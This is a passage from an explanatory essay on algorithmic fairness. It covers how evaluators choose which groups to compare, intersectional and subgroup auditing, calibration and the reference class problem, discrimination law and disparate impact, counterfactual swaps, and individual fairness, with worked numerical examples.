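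University admissions are an awkward case for the disadvantage view. Low intelligence is associated with poverty, so people of low intelligence are a disadvantaged group, but few would say that a university discriminates by preferring able students. Fair equality of chances can avoid this problem if ability is treated as a justifier rather than a morally arbitrary trait. That leaves open whether ability does justify a university place.

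### People born on a Tuesday

Machine learning systems can sort people in ways that no person would think of. Wachter uses the term "algorithmic groups" for two kinds of group. Some are groups that people can understand but the law doesn't protect, such as dog owners, gamblers and single parents. Others are built from mouse movements, web traffic or the pixels of a photograph, and nobody can make sense of them. Lawyers can treat an algorithmic group that overlaps heavily with a protected group as a proxy for it, although the link is difficult to prove. The new problem comes from algorithmic groups that don't overlap heavily with any protected group.

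A lender's model might give lower scores to people born on a Tuesday because of an accident in its training data. These people have no shared history, and no one looks down on them. Wachter concedes that groups like this, which algorithms create, typically fail the usual requirements for legal protection, and that decisions against them don't express the belief in a group's inferiority that the law has traditionally condemned.

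Wachter wants the law to protect these groups anyway, because they stand to lose the same things as protected groups, such as loans, jobs and access to services. People can plan their lives around criteria that they know about and can influence. A student can work for better grades to get into university, but an applicant can't work on her mouse movements if she doesn't know that they count, or if the model will use something else next month. Wachter calls this artificial immutability, meaning that the trait is fixed for practical purposes because the person has no control over it. In her view, transparency alone would not help, because a borrower who learns that being born on a Tuesday counted against her still can't change it.

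One good reason to hesitate is that her complaint applies to everyone the model scores. People born on a Wednesday didn't choose their birthday either, and they can't plan around the model any better than she can. Her complaint therefore seems to be a stronger argument for rules about which criteria a lender may use than for adding a group to a list.

The other reason is a lack of evidence. A group has a stronger claim to protection if its members lose out repeatedly than if one lender refuses them once. Repeated losses are hard to show when the group has no name and may disappear when the developers retrain the model.

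It may be easier to look for individuals who repeatedly lose out. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, only one in 100,000 creditworthy applicants who try all five will be refused by all of them. If all five lenders use the same model and the same data, one in ten will. An evaluator could count these people without knowing what they have in common, and the count would include the Tuesday group's losses. It would show that some creditworthy people were refused by every lender, but not why.

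### Asking the people affected

Mahamadou and colleagues also studied three AI tools that Stanford Health Care was considering. They spoke with 28 people, including patients, clinicians and developers, 20 individually and the rest in two patient focus groups. Among other things, they asked whether any groups of patients or clinicians were more likely than others to be harmed. The interviews were part of the hospital's ethics assessment, which is meant mainly to bring out conflicts of values. The assessment also produced a list of 11 groups at risk, most defined by illness, treatment or social circumstances.

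A tool called LabAlert predicts when a patient's next blood test is likely to show no change, so that doctors can skip it. One clinician worried about patients who have recently bled and are restarting blood thinners, because they need several days of monitoring even though their results may look stable. Another clinician thought that dialysis patients might keep having unnecessary blood draws, because their results fluctuate too much for the tool to issue an alert. The same clinician, when asked about racial minorities, could not think of a problem.

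HeartRead screens electrocardiograms for signs of a rare heart condition. A developer pointed out that some patterns that suggest disease in a person of northern European ancestry can be normal in a young Black athlete. SendOff predicts which patients will return to the hospital within 30 days, so staff can give them extra help after discharge. For SendOff, people named patients with limited English, who may not understand their medication instructions, and patients who were poor, uninsured or without stable housing. One patient worried about people treated outside Stanford, who might be missing from the training data. A developer said that earlier versions had done worse for several groups, including frail patients and those with diabetes.

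None of the 73 published studies had compared patients by their English proficiency, so the interviews clearly added something. But they mostly recorded worries. Apart from the developer's report on earlier versions of SendOff, they offer little evidence that the tools actually served these groups less well, and all three cases come from one hospital. Interviewees can also name only problems they know about or can imagine.

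It is also debatable whether all 11 are matters of fairness. If LabAlert fails patients on blood thinners, we could call it unsafe for them rather than unfair. A narrower definition of group fairness keeps a clearer link to injustice, but it works only if someone else checks for clinical failures. Mahamadou and colleagues prefer a broader definition that includes clinical and institutional groups. They cite a breast cancer screening system, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, that performed fairly across race, ethnicity and age but worse for some groups defined by imaging and pathology. They also report that improving breast cancer prediction for patients with dense breasts reduced disparities for Black patients, so clinical and demographic categories can be connected.

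### Places as well as people

All the approaches so far group people by their own characteristics. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2025) argues that fairness research should also measure the conditions people live in. The paper defines a social determinant as a feature of a context, such as a neighborhood, an institution or a policy. Social forces must substantially shape how that feature varies between contexts. If the feature is an average over a group of people, the group's boundaries must not depend on those people's characteristics.

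School funding per pupil in a zip code area counts as a social determinant. An applicant's race does not, because it belongs to the individual. The zip code does not count either, because it is only a label, and a government can improve an area's schools but not its zip code. The racial makeup of a zip code area counts, but that of a historically redlined district does not, because officials drew those districts based on residents' race.

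Tang and colleagues support their case with differences among people whom a standard audit by race and sex would put in one group. In California, Black women in the least deprived areas had a median annual income of $38,000, compared with $18,800 in the most deprived. Some gap is to be expected, since the index they use ranks areas by socioeconomic disadvantage, so their medical data are more interesting. In one American healthcare system, White women in poorer areas had their first breast cancer screening more than three years later on average than White women in richer areas, and the gap in medians was nearly five years. The system used the same screening guideline everywhere, so the guideline can't explain the gap. Possible explanations include poor transport, limited access to care, and differences in the ages of the women living in each area.

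Tang and colleagues propose "Social Determinant Parity," which would compare outcomes between areas with different levels of deprivation, much as existing metrics compare races. For measurement, area deprivation can reasonably be treated as one more group variable. Tang and colleagues argue that a social determinant is different because it is a condition that someone can change, and because its effects cut across demographic groups. The difference matters more for the remedy. If a model underserves people in deprived areas, its developers can adjust the model, but others can also improve conditions in those areas, for example by opening a clinic.

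### Five lists for one tool

Suppose evaluators at a US hospital want to know whether SendOff fairly chooses which patients get extra help after discharge. Depending on where they start, they could produce lists like these.

| Starting point | Groups they might compare | Someone they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Social salience | Race, sex, age, religion, perhaps housing status | A patient with diabetes |
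| A closed legal list of race, sex, age and disability | Those four | A patient without a home |
| Systematic disadvantage | Black, disabled, poor and unhoused patients, each against everyone else | A man whom the tool underrates because he is a man |
| Concerns raised in interviews | Limited English, poverty, certain illnesses, treatment outside Stanford | A member of a religious minority nobody mentioned |
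| Social determinants | More and less deprived areas, long and short journeys to follow-up care | A poor patient in a rich area |

The lists overlap, and evaluators can combine them. A team might sensibly take the legal list as a minimum, since ignoring it could be unlawful, and then add groups for which someone can describe how the tool would fail. Every addition has drawbacks, however. Mahamadou and colleagues note that hospitals don't reliably record housing or language needs, and that collecting more personal data raises privacy problems. Who should decide the final list is a separate and more political question.

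### What happens to the groups left out

Leaving a group off the list can hide a large gap. In an invented example, SendOff identifies 80% of the fluent English speakers who need extra help, but only 50% of the patients with limited English who need it. If a tenth of the men and a tenth of the women who need help have limited English, the tool identifies 77% of those men and 77% of those women, and a comparison by sex shows no gap.

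A comparison by ethnicity might show part of the problem. If 30% of the Hispanic patients who need help have limited English, compared with 5% of everyone else, the tool finds 71% of the Hispanic patients and 78.5% of the others. The gap is 7.5 percentage points instead of 30. Developers who saw only the smaller gap might adjust the scores of all Hispanic patients, including the fluent speakers the tool already served well, and do nothing for a Vietnamese patient who can't read her discharge instructions.

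The remedy can also harm people left off the list. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematical model of a selective college that reserves places for minority applicants. Applicants come from either a rich or a poor region, and minority applicants are more concentrated in the poor one. Applicants' preparation depends only on their region. A White applicant from the poor region therefore has the same disadvantages as a minority applicant from there, but gets no reserved place and competes with White applicants from the rich region for the remaining places.

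If minority applicants make up 200 of 1,000 applicants and get 30 of 100 places, their admission rate is 15%, about 1.7 times the 8.75% rate for everyone else. According to a theorem by Tang and colleagues, the college will then demand a higher score from non-minority applicants in the poor region than from minority applicants in the rich region, unless the regions differ enough in preparation. With these numbers, avoiding that outcome requires some cutoff score that applicants from the rich region reach at least 1.7 times as often as applicants from the poor region. Tang and colleagues call it a paradox that a quota of the same size becomes more likely to create this disadvantage as the regions become more equal.

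The model is deliberately simple and omits racial discrimination within a region or school. The paradox also depends on how the college fills its places. If it used a single cutoff for each racial group, the minority cutoff would be lower however far apart the regions were. This is because minority applicants would be less well prepared on average and still get in at a higher rate. Poor White applicants would then always face a higher bar than rich minority applicants. In either version, an audit that compared only racial groups would miss the burden on poor White applicants, because it would average them with rich White applicants.

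## How finely to divide people, and whether groups are comparable

Averaging can hide unfairness even when every relevant trait is on the list. Suppose 400 equally creditworthy people apply to a lender, which lends only to Black men and white women.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants who get a loan | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants who get a loan | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
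| All applicants who get a loan | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

Loan approval rates can be equal across races and across sexes even when no Black woman and no white man gets a loan. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) use this example to illustrate what they call fairness gerrymandering, which can be deliberate or accidental. They report that standard machine learning methods can produce similar violations on real data.

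The philosopher Benjamin Eva argues that parity need not hold in every cell of such a table, only for groups with social, political or historical significance. In his example, an algorithm that scores drivers' risk treats old drivers with good credit too harshly and old drivers with bad credit too leniently, compared with young drivers. Because the two errors cancel out, Eva considers the algorithm fair to old drivers. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that this is little consolation to the old driver with good credit. Black women are a significant group on almost any account, so Eva could still condemn the lender. Eva and Hu disagree about finer divisions, such as credit score within age.

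Language models also react to combinations of traits in ways that tests of one trait can miss. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, took test items that mention one trait and added a second, so that "female employee" might become "older female employee". They gave both versions to ten models, all of which have since been surpassed by newer ones. In one task, the models judged whether a passage was biased. Adding "white" to the items about gender barely changed Llama 3.3 70B's score, from 0.560 to 0.562 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though 21% of its right answers became wrong and 22% of its wrong answers became right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the same items fell from 0.47 to 0.35 with "white" and rose to 0.64 with "Black".

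The extra word alone doesn't seem to explain such changes. In a task where models chose the least biased of several options, adding "Black" raised the scores of five models by 0.10 on average, while adding the neutral word "standing" lowered them by less than 0.01. Zhang and colleagues caution that their edited items measure how sensitive a benchmark's conclusions are, not how often real people are harmed.

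The direction of a model's errors can also depend on which traits an evaluator combines. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) found that models were more accurate on items that reinforced stereotypes than on items that contradicted them when the items combined race with socioeconomic status. For five of six models, the reverse was true when the items combined race with gender.

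### Parity over many subgroups

Auditors can also check combinations of traits, but they cannot require parity for every possible subgroup. The people a classifier gets wrong are themselves a subgroup, with an error rate of 100%, so every imperfect classifier would fail. Kearns and colleagues propose choosing a class of subgroups in advance, made up of all the groups that a certain type of rule can define from the protected traits. One such class contains every "and" combination, such as "Black and female and over 60". Another contains every group defined by whether a weighted sum of traits exceeds a cutoff. If an auditor has enough data, limiting the type of rule keeps them from tailoring a group to a classifier's accidental mistakes.

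For approval rates, their condition is that every group g in the class satisfies

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ

where α is the group's share of the population, β is the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate, and γ is the largest violation the evaluator will tolerate. Black women in the lending example are a quarter of the applicants, and their approval rate is 50 points below the overall rate, so their violation is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

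Multiplying by group size makes large gaps count for little when the group is small. If a lender approves half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 1% of them, the violation is only 0.005. Kearns and colleagues allow evaluators to ignore very small groups because there is too little data to estimate their rates reliably. That is a good statistical reason, but it means the smallest groups can suffer the largest gaps without breaking the rule.

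### Searching for the worst-treated group

An auditor can calculate the rate for each group when there are only a handful, but has to search when there are thousands. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to a known problem called weak agnostic learning. In that problem, an algorithm receives labeled examples and must find a rule that beats guessing whenever some rule in a given class beats guessing by a set margin. "Agnostic" means that nobody assumes any rule in the class fits the examples perfectly.

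An auditor can turn an audit into a learning problem by treating the lender's decisions as labels and trying to predict them from protected traits alone. In the example, neither race nor sex alone predicts the decisions better than a coin toss, but the rule "everyone except Black women gets a loan" correctly predicts the decisions for 300 of the 400 applicants. When half of all applicants get loans, any rule that beats guessing identifies a group whose approval rate differs from the average, and any such group can be turned into a rule that beats guessing. A method for finding these rules can therefore also find these groups, and vice versa, with some loss of precision.

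Under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can solve every case of this learning problem in a reasonable time, even when the rules are simple "and" combinations. Auditing is therefore just as hard in the worst case. Real data are often easier, and ordinary methods such as logistic regression sometimes work for auditing. But a badly treated group may still exist even if such a method finds none.

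To train a fair classifier, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms, the Learner and the Auditor. In each round, the Learner chooses a classifier that minimizes errors plus any penalties the Auditor has imposed. The Auditor then examines the mixture of all the classifiers chosen so far, finds the subgroup with the largest violation, and imposes a penalty if that violation exceeds γ. The game continues until neither player can gain much by changing its choice. The final classifier is the mixture, which makes each decision with a classifier drawn at random. Their proofs assume both players can solve their learning problems perfectly, which no practical method guarantees.

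They tested a simplified version on 1,994 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime and comparing false positive rates across subgroups defined by 18 traits, most of them racial. Always predicting low crime would be wrong about 30% of the time. The trained classifiers ranged from 21% error with no measured unfairness to 12% error with an unfairness of 0.025. An unfairness of 0.025 could represent a 25-point gap in false positive rates for a group whose low-crime communities made up a tenth of the data. The test used the same data for training and evaluation, and its records described communities instead of individuals.

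Developers can also combine several simpler fixes, though the results are hard to predict. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) presents a toolkit of twelve techniques for reducing gaps between subgroups and tests it on a model that predicts stroke risk. Some combinations improved both fairness and accuracy, while others had no effect or made things worse.

### How quickly the cells shrink

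Each yes-or-no trait doubles the number of cells, so d traits produce 2ᵈ cells. If 10,000 people are spread evenly across them, the cells soon become too small to compare as traits are added.

| Yes-or-no traits | Cells | Average people per cell | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2,500 | ±2 points |
| 5 | 32 | 313 | ±6 points |
| 8 | 256 | 39 | ±16 points |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | ±31 points |

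The margins assume a rate near 50% and the usual 95% confidence level. Real populations are uneven, so many cells would be smaller than average or empty. Testing many cells also produces false alarms. With 256 cells and a 5% significance test, about 13 would seem unequal even if the system treated everyone alike.

Kearns and colleagues note that the data needed to estimate 2ᵈ quantities grows only in proportion to d. That much data is enough for their size-weighted measure, but measuring the gap inside each cell to the same precision takes far more people. Some rules drop small groups. New York City's audit requirement for automated hiring tools, for example, lets auditors exclude any category with less than 2% of the data. If that rule were applied to the cells formed by six evenly split, two-valued traits, each cell would hold about 1.6% of people, so auditors could exclude every cell.

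Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, argues that the rapid growth in the number of subgroups is mostly a theoretical problem. Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar who introduced the term intersectionality, made her case with only Black and white men and women. Wang recommends using the law, history and knowledge of the setting to decide which combinations to examine. This keeps the number of combinations manageable, but it works only if people already suspect the right ones. An automated search can find a group nobody had thought of, and evaluators can then check that group on new data to rule out a false alarm.

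### One score, several groups

Finer divisions also complicate what a score means for an individual. Defenders of calibration within groups, a relative of sufficiency in which scores match actual rates, often say that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" regardless of a person's group. Hu disagrees. In her example, an algorithm gives a score of 8, meaning an 80% chance, to eight groups of equal size. The table shows how many in each group have the outcome.

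| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Black, age 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, age 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, age 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, age 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age, since the average is 80% for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds. It is not calibrated by sex, since the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman. Her chance seems to be 80% if we consider her race or age, 67.5% if we consider her sex, and 70% if we consider all three. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many classes with different rates, and we can't determine from the rates which class to use.

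Hu's argument has three premises:

1. Everyone belongs to many groups, and unless a predictor is perfect, the same score goes with different rates in some of them.
2. Calibration within a group settles what a person's score means only if that group is the right reference class for that person.
3. Nobody has shown that the groups evaluators usually choose are the right reference classes for everyone, and they very probably aren't.

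It follows that calibration within the chosen groups doesn't settle what any particular person's score means.

To support the first premise, Hu points out that we can always form a group from the people a predictor gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues exclude such after-the-fact groups, so a critic could ignore this one. Multicalibration can make an imperfect predictor approximately calibrated across a large class of groups defined in advance. But Emily's groups are ordinary, and multicalibration does not determine whether the class includes the right group for her.

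A critic of the second premise might say that we should use the narrowest group with enough data, which would put Emily's chance at 70%. That seems sensible, but learning that she has a disability might change the figure again, and the data would soon run out. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an essay on statistical evidence in law, proposes choosing the class by model selection, a set of statistical methods for deciding between competing models. Hu argues that with a general method for finding the right class, we could look up its rate directly and would no longer need calibration for reassurance. That may not follow, because a judge who sees only a score might lack the method while the developer has it. Calibration within the right classes would then give the judge useful information.

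The third premise is hard to deny. If race were the right reference class for everyone, no other fact about a person could change the estimate, but in the example Emily's sex clearly changes it.

Defenders of calibration can instead claim that a randomly chosen woman and a randomly chosen man with the same score have the same expected chance. Hu calls this cold comfort to the individual. It may still be useful to an auditor, who looks for patterns across groups, and fair equality of chances also compares only generic members of groups. Hu allows that calibration might have some other justification, such as helping to uncover other kinds of unfairness. Her argument therefore undermines a popular reason for calibration more than calibration itself. It also applies to other group statistics when people use them to reassure an individual.

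The choice of reference class may cause less trouble when a model scores many people. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show that if two models disagree substantially about many people, the disagreement can be used to improve at least one of them. Suppose model A gives 1,000 people an average risk of 70%, and model B gives the same people 50%. If 52% turn out to have the outcome, A's average is 18 points too high. Lowering A's scores for the group by that amount makes A more accurate. Every correction reduces error, so repeating the procedure must soon end, leaving two models that agree about almost everyone.

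They emphasize that both models may still be wrong, because the procedure guarantees only that they agree. They also discuss Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom the models still disagree. They suggest that because there are few people like him, an institution could send his case to experts or use whichever prediction favors him. This advice is reasonable, but the guarantee limits disagreement only as a share of the whole population, so most of that 1% could belong to one small minority.

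### Methods that don't carry over

In the formulas so far, race, sex and disability are interchangeable variables. Wang argues that fairness research has taken this interchangeability too far. One benchmark she discusses starts from 16 documented stereotypes, including "Women should not be in the STEM fields", and applies each one to every group on its list. This produces a sentence claiming that Asians should not be in these fields, which is closer to the opposite of a common stereotype. A model's response to it reveals little about whether the model stereotypes Asian people.

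She gives several other examples. Calling a Black person "articulate" can be a subtle insult, but people are unlikely to hear it as an insult when the word describes a member of another marginalized group. The Bogardus Social Distance Scale measures prejudice partly by asking people whether they would marry someone from another group, so it works poorly for measuring a heterosexual man's prejudice against women. A popular discrimination test for language models compares people over 60 with younger people, although the main US law on age discrimination at work protects people aged 40 and over. The same test covers decisions about both lending and dating, and considering someone's age or gender may be quite reasonable when choosing whom to date.

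Counting a multiracial person in two racial groups may be informative, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful. Disabled people differ so much from one another that an average over all of them can hide harm to some. Researchers often assume that half of a workforce should be women, but no single benchmark works for race. American Indians and Alaska Natives, for example, make up about 3% of the US population but 22% of Alaska's.

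Wang doesn't think every group needs its own method. Researchers can measure wage gaps in much the same way for any group, and extending an existing measure to disabled people can draw attention to a neglected problem. But she asks researchers to justify each extension. Her examples show that extensions can fail, though not how often. They are most convincing when the harm depends on what words mean, as it does with stereotypes and insults. Being refused a loan costs people money whatever group they belong to, so an audit of loan decisions should be easier to extend to other groups.

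Her argument also gives a reason to doubt the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which assumes that the correct answer stays the same when an item gains a second trait. Experts approved 93.5% of the items in a sample, but a sentence that stereotypes women may not stereotype Asian women, so a model that changes its answer may sometimes be right.

### Deciding who belongs to a group

People can report their own group, observers can judge it, or software can infer it. These sources sometimes conflict. For example, a woman might describe herself as multiracial on a form while employers see her as Black. Observers' judgments matter more for studying how strangers treat people, while self-reports are better for finding out whether a chatbot misgenders its users.

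Labels can also go out of date. Age changes predictably, gender can change unpredictably, and official racial categories change with policy. In 1997 the United States split its category for Asians and Pacific Islanders in two, so older records can't show which of the new categories a person would have chosen.

Researchers often use names to signal race or gender to a model. Most names signal both, so it is hard to vary race alone. Names don't signal disability, though Wang recalls reviewers asking her to extend a name-based analysis of race to disability. Pronouns in English and Spanish indicate gender but not race. Software can guess gender from photographs, but a wrong guess can itself harm the person pictured.

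A common method for estimating race in loan applications and medical records (BISG) uses a person's surname and neighborhood. Its errors can make a gap between groups look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose a lender approves 80% of 1,000 white applicants and 60% of 1,000 Black applicants, a gap of 20 points. If software assigns a random fifth of each group to the other, the gap appears to be 12 points (76% against 64%). Now suppose the lender approves 50% of the 500 Black applicants who live in mostly Black areas and 70% of the other 500. If the software labels the first 500 correctly but labels the other 500 as white, the gap appears to be about 27 points (77% against 50%).

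### When nobody recorded the groups

Evaluators often have no demographic data. European data protection law restricts the collection of information about ethnic origin and religion, and many people prefer not to provide it. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) surveys the alternatives. One is to group people by a trait closer to the cause of the problem. Gender Shades, a study of facial analysis software, grouped faces by skin type because racial categories vary between places and over time. For software that detects toxic language, dialect may matter more than race. Such traits can help developers find a fault, though a legal audit may still require the protected category.

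Evaluators can also look for the worst-served part of the population without defining groups in advance, an idea based on Rawls's concern for the least advantaged. The survey warns that this part may consist mainly of misclassified cases, so improving results for it may not help any disadvantaged community. Another option is to check whether similar people get similar results, but this requires a definition of similarity. Deleting race from a model's inputs does not measure fairness, though some people regard it as fair in itself.

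Evaluators of language models can also write the trait into the prompt, as Zhang and colleagues did, so that they know the group without asking users for it. The results show how a model responds to an identity that someone mentions, but not how well it serves people who never mention theirs. A lender that wants to know whether it refuses Black women more often than white women still needs race and gender labels for at least a sample of its applicants, and those who volunteer this information may differ from those who decline.

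## What counts as treating people alike

A lender that knows which applicants are Black and which are white still has to decide what treating them alike means. It could consider the same facts about everyone, give the same answer to applicants with the same finances, or make sure its decisions leave neither group worse off than the other. "Treatment" can thus refer to the reasons or inputs behind a decision, the decision or other output itself, or the result for the person.

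A bank that charges every customer the same monthly fee, without looking at race, uses the same reasons and produces the same output for everyone. The results still differ by race if the fee drives out mostly poor customers and a larger share of Black customers are poor. Airport screeners also treat everyone the same by scanning every bag, even though some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden, which is a difference that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry notes that people regard this sameness as fair.

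The maxim "treat like cases alike" doesn't settle which meaning to use. The same entry points out that both sides in the COMPAS dispute could appeal to it, one by comparing defendants with the same outcome and the other by comparing defendants with the same score.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry gives a generic definition of discrimination as disadvantaging someone because of a trait they have. Philosophers disagree about what "because of" means. On one reading, the trait must be among the decision-maker's motives. This fits an employer who fires a woman because he dislikes women, but does not easily cover an employer whose bias is unconscious. On the other reading, the trait only has to be part of the causal explanation of the disadvantage.

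The causal reading covers both direct and indirect discrimination. In direct discrimination, someone's thought about the trait explains the treatment, such as an employer's thought that the worker is a woman. Indirect discrimination doesn't require anyone to think about the trait. An employer who hires only high school graduates, in a place where a smaller share of Black people than white people have finished high school, disadvantages Black applicants without considering anyone's race.

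Whether discrimination is direct or indirect does not depend on intention. A manager with an unconscious bias can discriminate directly without meaning to, and a sexist owner can discriminate indirectly on purpose by adopting a height requirement that he knows will exclude most of the women.

*Stealing Bread and Sleeping Beneath Bridges*, a philosophical article on indirect discrimination, defines it as equal treatment that disadvantages people because of their group membership. The title alludes to the novelist Anatole France's remark that the law forbids rich and poor alike to steal bread or sleep under bridges. One of the article's cases is a hospital that assigns doctors to patients by competence and availability, regardless of sex. The policy applies to everyone, but it disadvantages some patients from religious minorities with strict rules about contact between the sexes, who refuse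 care or feel shamed by receiving it.

A proxy that matches a trait perfectly is harder to classify. If every woman in a factory were shorter than every man, a height rule could pick out exactly the women without mentioning sex. Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen argue that using such a proxy is a third kind of discrimination, which they call "non-direct", distinct from both direct and indirect discrimination.

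### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US employment law makes a similar distinction. *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that workers can bring two kinds of discrimination claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Disparate treatment means an employer deliberately treated someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact concerns effects, and an employer can be liable without intending harm.

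A disparate-impact case has up to three steps. The worker identifies a practice that falls more heavily on a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

The legal and philosophical distinctions don't match exactly, because the legal one depends on intent. The sexist owner's height rule is indirect discrimination because it affects women through their height, but a court that learned of his motive could treat it as disparate treatment.

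The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement since 2025. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to "deprioritize" it, as quoted by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for federally funded programs that December, and several other departments followed, including the Education Department in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In June 2026 the Justice Department also declared unconstitutional the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC has moved to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring tests and projected final action in November 2026.

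None of this amends Title VII. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims in court, and states can enforce their own laws. The agencies also stated that unequal outcomes can still help prove intentional discrimination, so American employers have a legal reason to compare outcomes by group even if they worry only about such claims.

### Two factory rules

Each meaning of treatment suggests a test. To check the reasons, evaluators can see whether the trait is one of the inputs. To check the output, they can change the trait and see whether the output changes, or compare the outputs for people who are similar in relevant ways. To check the results, they can compare rates between groups.

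*Stealing Bread and Sleeping Beneath Bridges* gives the example of a factory owner who installs assembly belts that only people at least 175 cm tall can work at, and fires everyone shorter. In the example, men average 180 cm and women 165 cm, with a standard deviation of about 7 cm for each, so about 24% of men and 92% of women are too short.

Software making the decisions for 100 men and 100 women with these heights could use the owner's rule or one that fires everyone below the average height for their sex.

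| Test | Fire everyone under 175 cm | Fire everyone below the average for their sex |
|---|---|---|
| Sex is not an input | Pass | Fail |
| Output stays the same when recorded sex changes | Pass | Fail |
| Men and women lose their jobs at equal rates | Fail (24 men, 92 women) | Pass (50 men, 50 women) |

Under the owner's rule, 8% of the women keep their jobs, compared with 76% of the men. Under the four-fifths rule, a common American rule of thumb, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the women's rate is about 11% of the men's.

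The alternative rule equalizes the rates by taking workers' sex into account. A 170 cm woman keeps her job but would lose it if the records listed her as a man. The rule also serves the factory badly, because it keeps women who can't work at the belts and fires 178 cm men who can. An evaluator who knew only that a rule had passed "the fairness test" would not know which of the two factories it came from.

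Unequal rates can also be due to chance. In the article's example, an owner fires half his workers by lottery and happens to draw all of the women. This isn't direct discrimination, because sex played no part in the draw. But in a factory with 15 men and 15 women, a fair lottery has about one chance in 155 million of selecting exactly the women, while the height rule has about a 30% chance of dismissing all 15 of them. A gap that large is strong evidence of a cause other than luck, but it doesn't show whether that cause was the belts or a dislike of women.

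### What to hold fixed in a swap

Swapping a trait is a version of what lawyers and philosophers call the "but for" test, used to determine whether a person would still have been disadvantaged without the trait. It is hard to decide what else to change along with the trait.

Under the owner's rule, a woman who is 168 cm tall loses her job. If evaluators change only her recorded sex, she still loses it, so the rule passes the test. But she is 3 cm taller than the average woman, and a man 3 cm taller than the average man would be 183 cm and keep his job. The rule therefore fails if evaluators let height change with sex.

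Text poses the same problem. Evaluators of the reference-letter system could change "Emily" to "James" in a manager's notes. But if the notes mention that she captained the women's rugby team, the evaluators must either leave in a puzzling detail or edit it too, which changes more than the name.

The philosopher Lily Hu argues that trying to settle this by holding fixed everything that isn't really part of the trait can be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her objection with a case of sexual harassment. A man fires a woman for rejecting his advances, and the test is whether he would have fired her if she had been a man. If we imagine that he is still attracted to the employee, he would have, and the firing does not seem to depend on her sex. If we hold his sexual orientation fixed instead, he makes no advances and doesn't fire the employee. To choose between these,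 we already need a view on whether being disadvantaged because of someone's sexual attraction to you counts as being disadvantaged because of your sex, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

Swapping is still useful. If a lender's model changes its answer when evaluators edit only the field for race, the change needs explaining, whatever the evaluators think about harder cases. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence about whether the model treats people alike.

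Swapping an applicant's sex to see whether a model's decision changes can miss discrimination, partly because two causes can each be enough for the same outcome. A hiring model might reject all women and also everyone without a degree. Changing the sex of a woman with no degree would not change the decision, so an evaluator who tested only applicants like her would miss the sexism. Swaps are more informative when evaluators include otherwise qualified applicants and compare the model's scores as well as its final decisions.

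### Treating similar people similarly

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a test in 2012 that doesn't start from groups. Their principle, individual fairness, is that people who are similar with respect to a task should be treated similarly. In mathematical form, for any two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is how much persons x and y differ in the respects that matter for the task. M(x) is the set of probabilities the system assigns to the possible outcomes for x, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. The difference between two people's outcome probabilities, measured by D, must not exceed the difference between the people, measured by d.

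Sharp cutoffs usually violate this condition. The owner's rule dismisses a worker who is 174.9 cm tall and keeps one who is 175.1 cm tall, though they are almost the same height. If evaluators count each centimeter as a difference of 0.05, the chance of dismissal can change by at most five percentage points per centimeter. The factory would have to spread the change from certain dismissal to certain retention over at least 20 cm, using a lottery for everyone in between. Workers may find this stranger than a cutoff, particularly if people below 175 cm can't do the job.

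The larger problem is how to choose d. A textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, *Relative notions of fairness*, stresses that similarity is "not a given". It depends on the goal of the decision, and people often take that goal for granted. A woman of 168 cm and a man of 183 cm differ greatly if the factory's goal is to staff the belts as installed, but they may be equally suitable if the goal is to employ people who could do the work with a platform to stand on.

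The chapter distinguishes several views of equality of opportunity that lead to different measures of similarity. On a narrow view, an employer compares people as they are now. On an intermediate view, the employer should sometimes treat people who seem different as similar, because past injustice or misfortune caused the difference. For example, two applicants for an engineering course might have equal talent but different math scores because one went to a school that taught no advanced math. They are dissimilar on the narrow view but may be similar on the intermediate one. A broader view requires society to be organized so that people with similar ability and ambition can achieve similar things, which no admissions tool could bring about alone.

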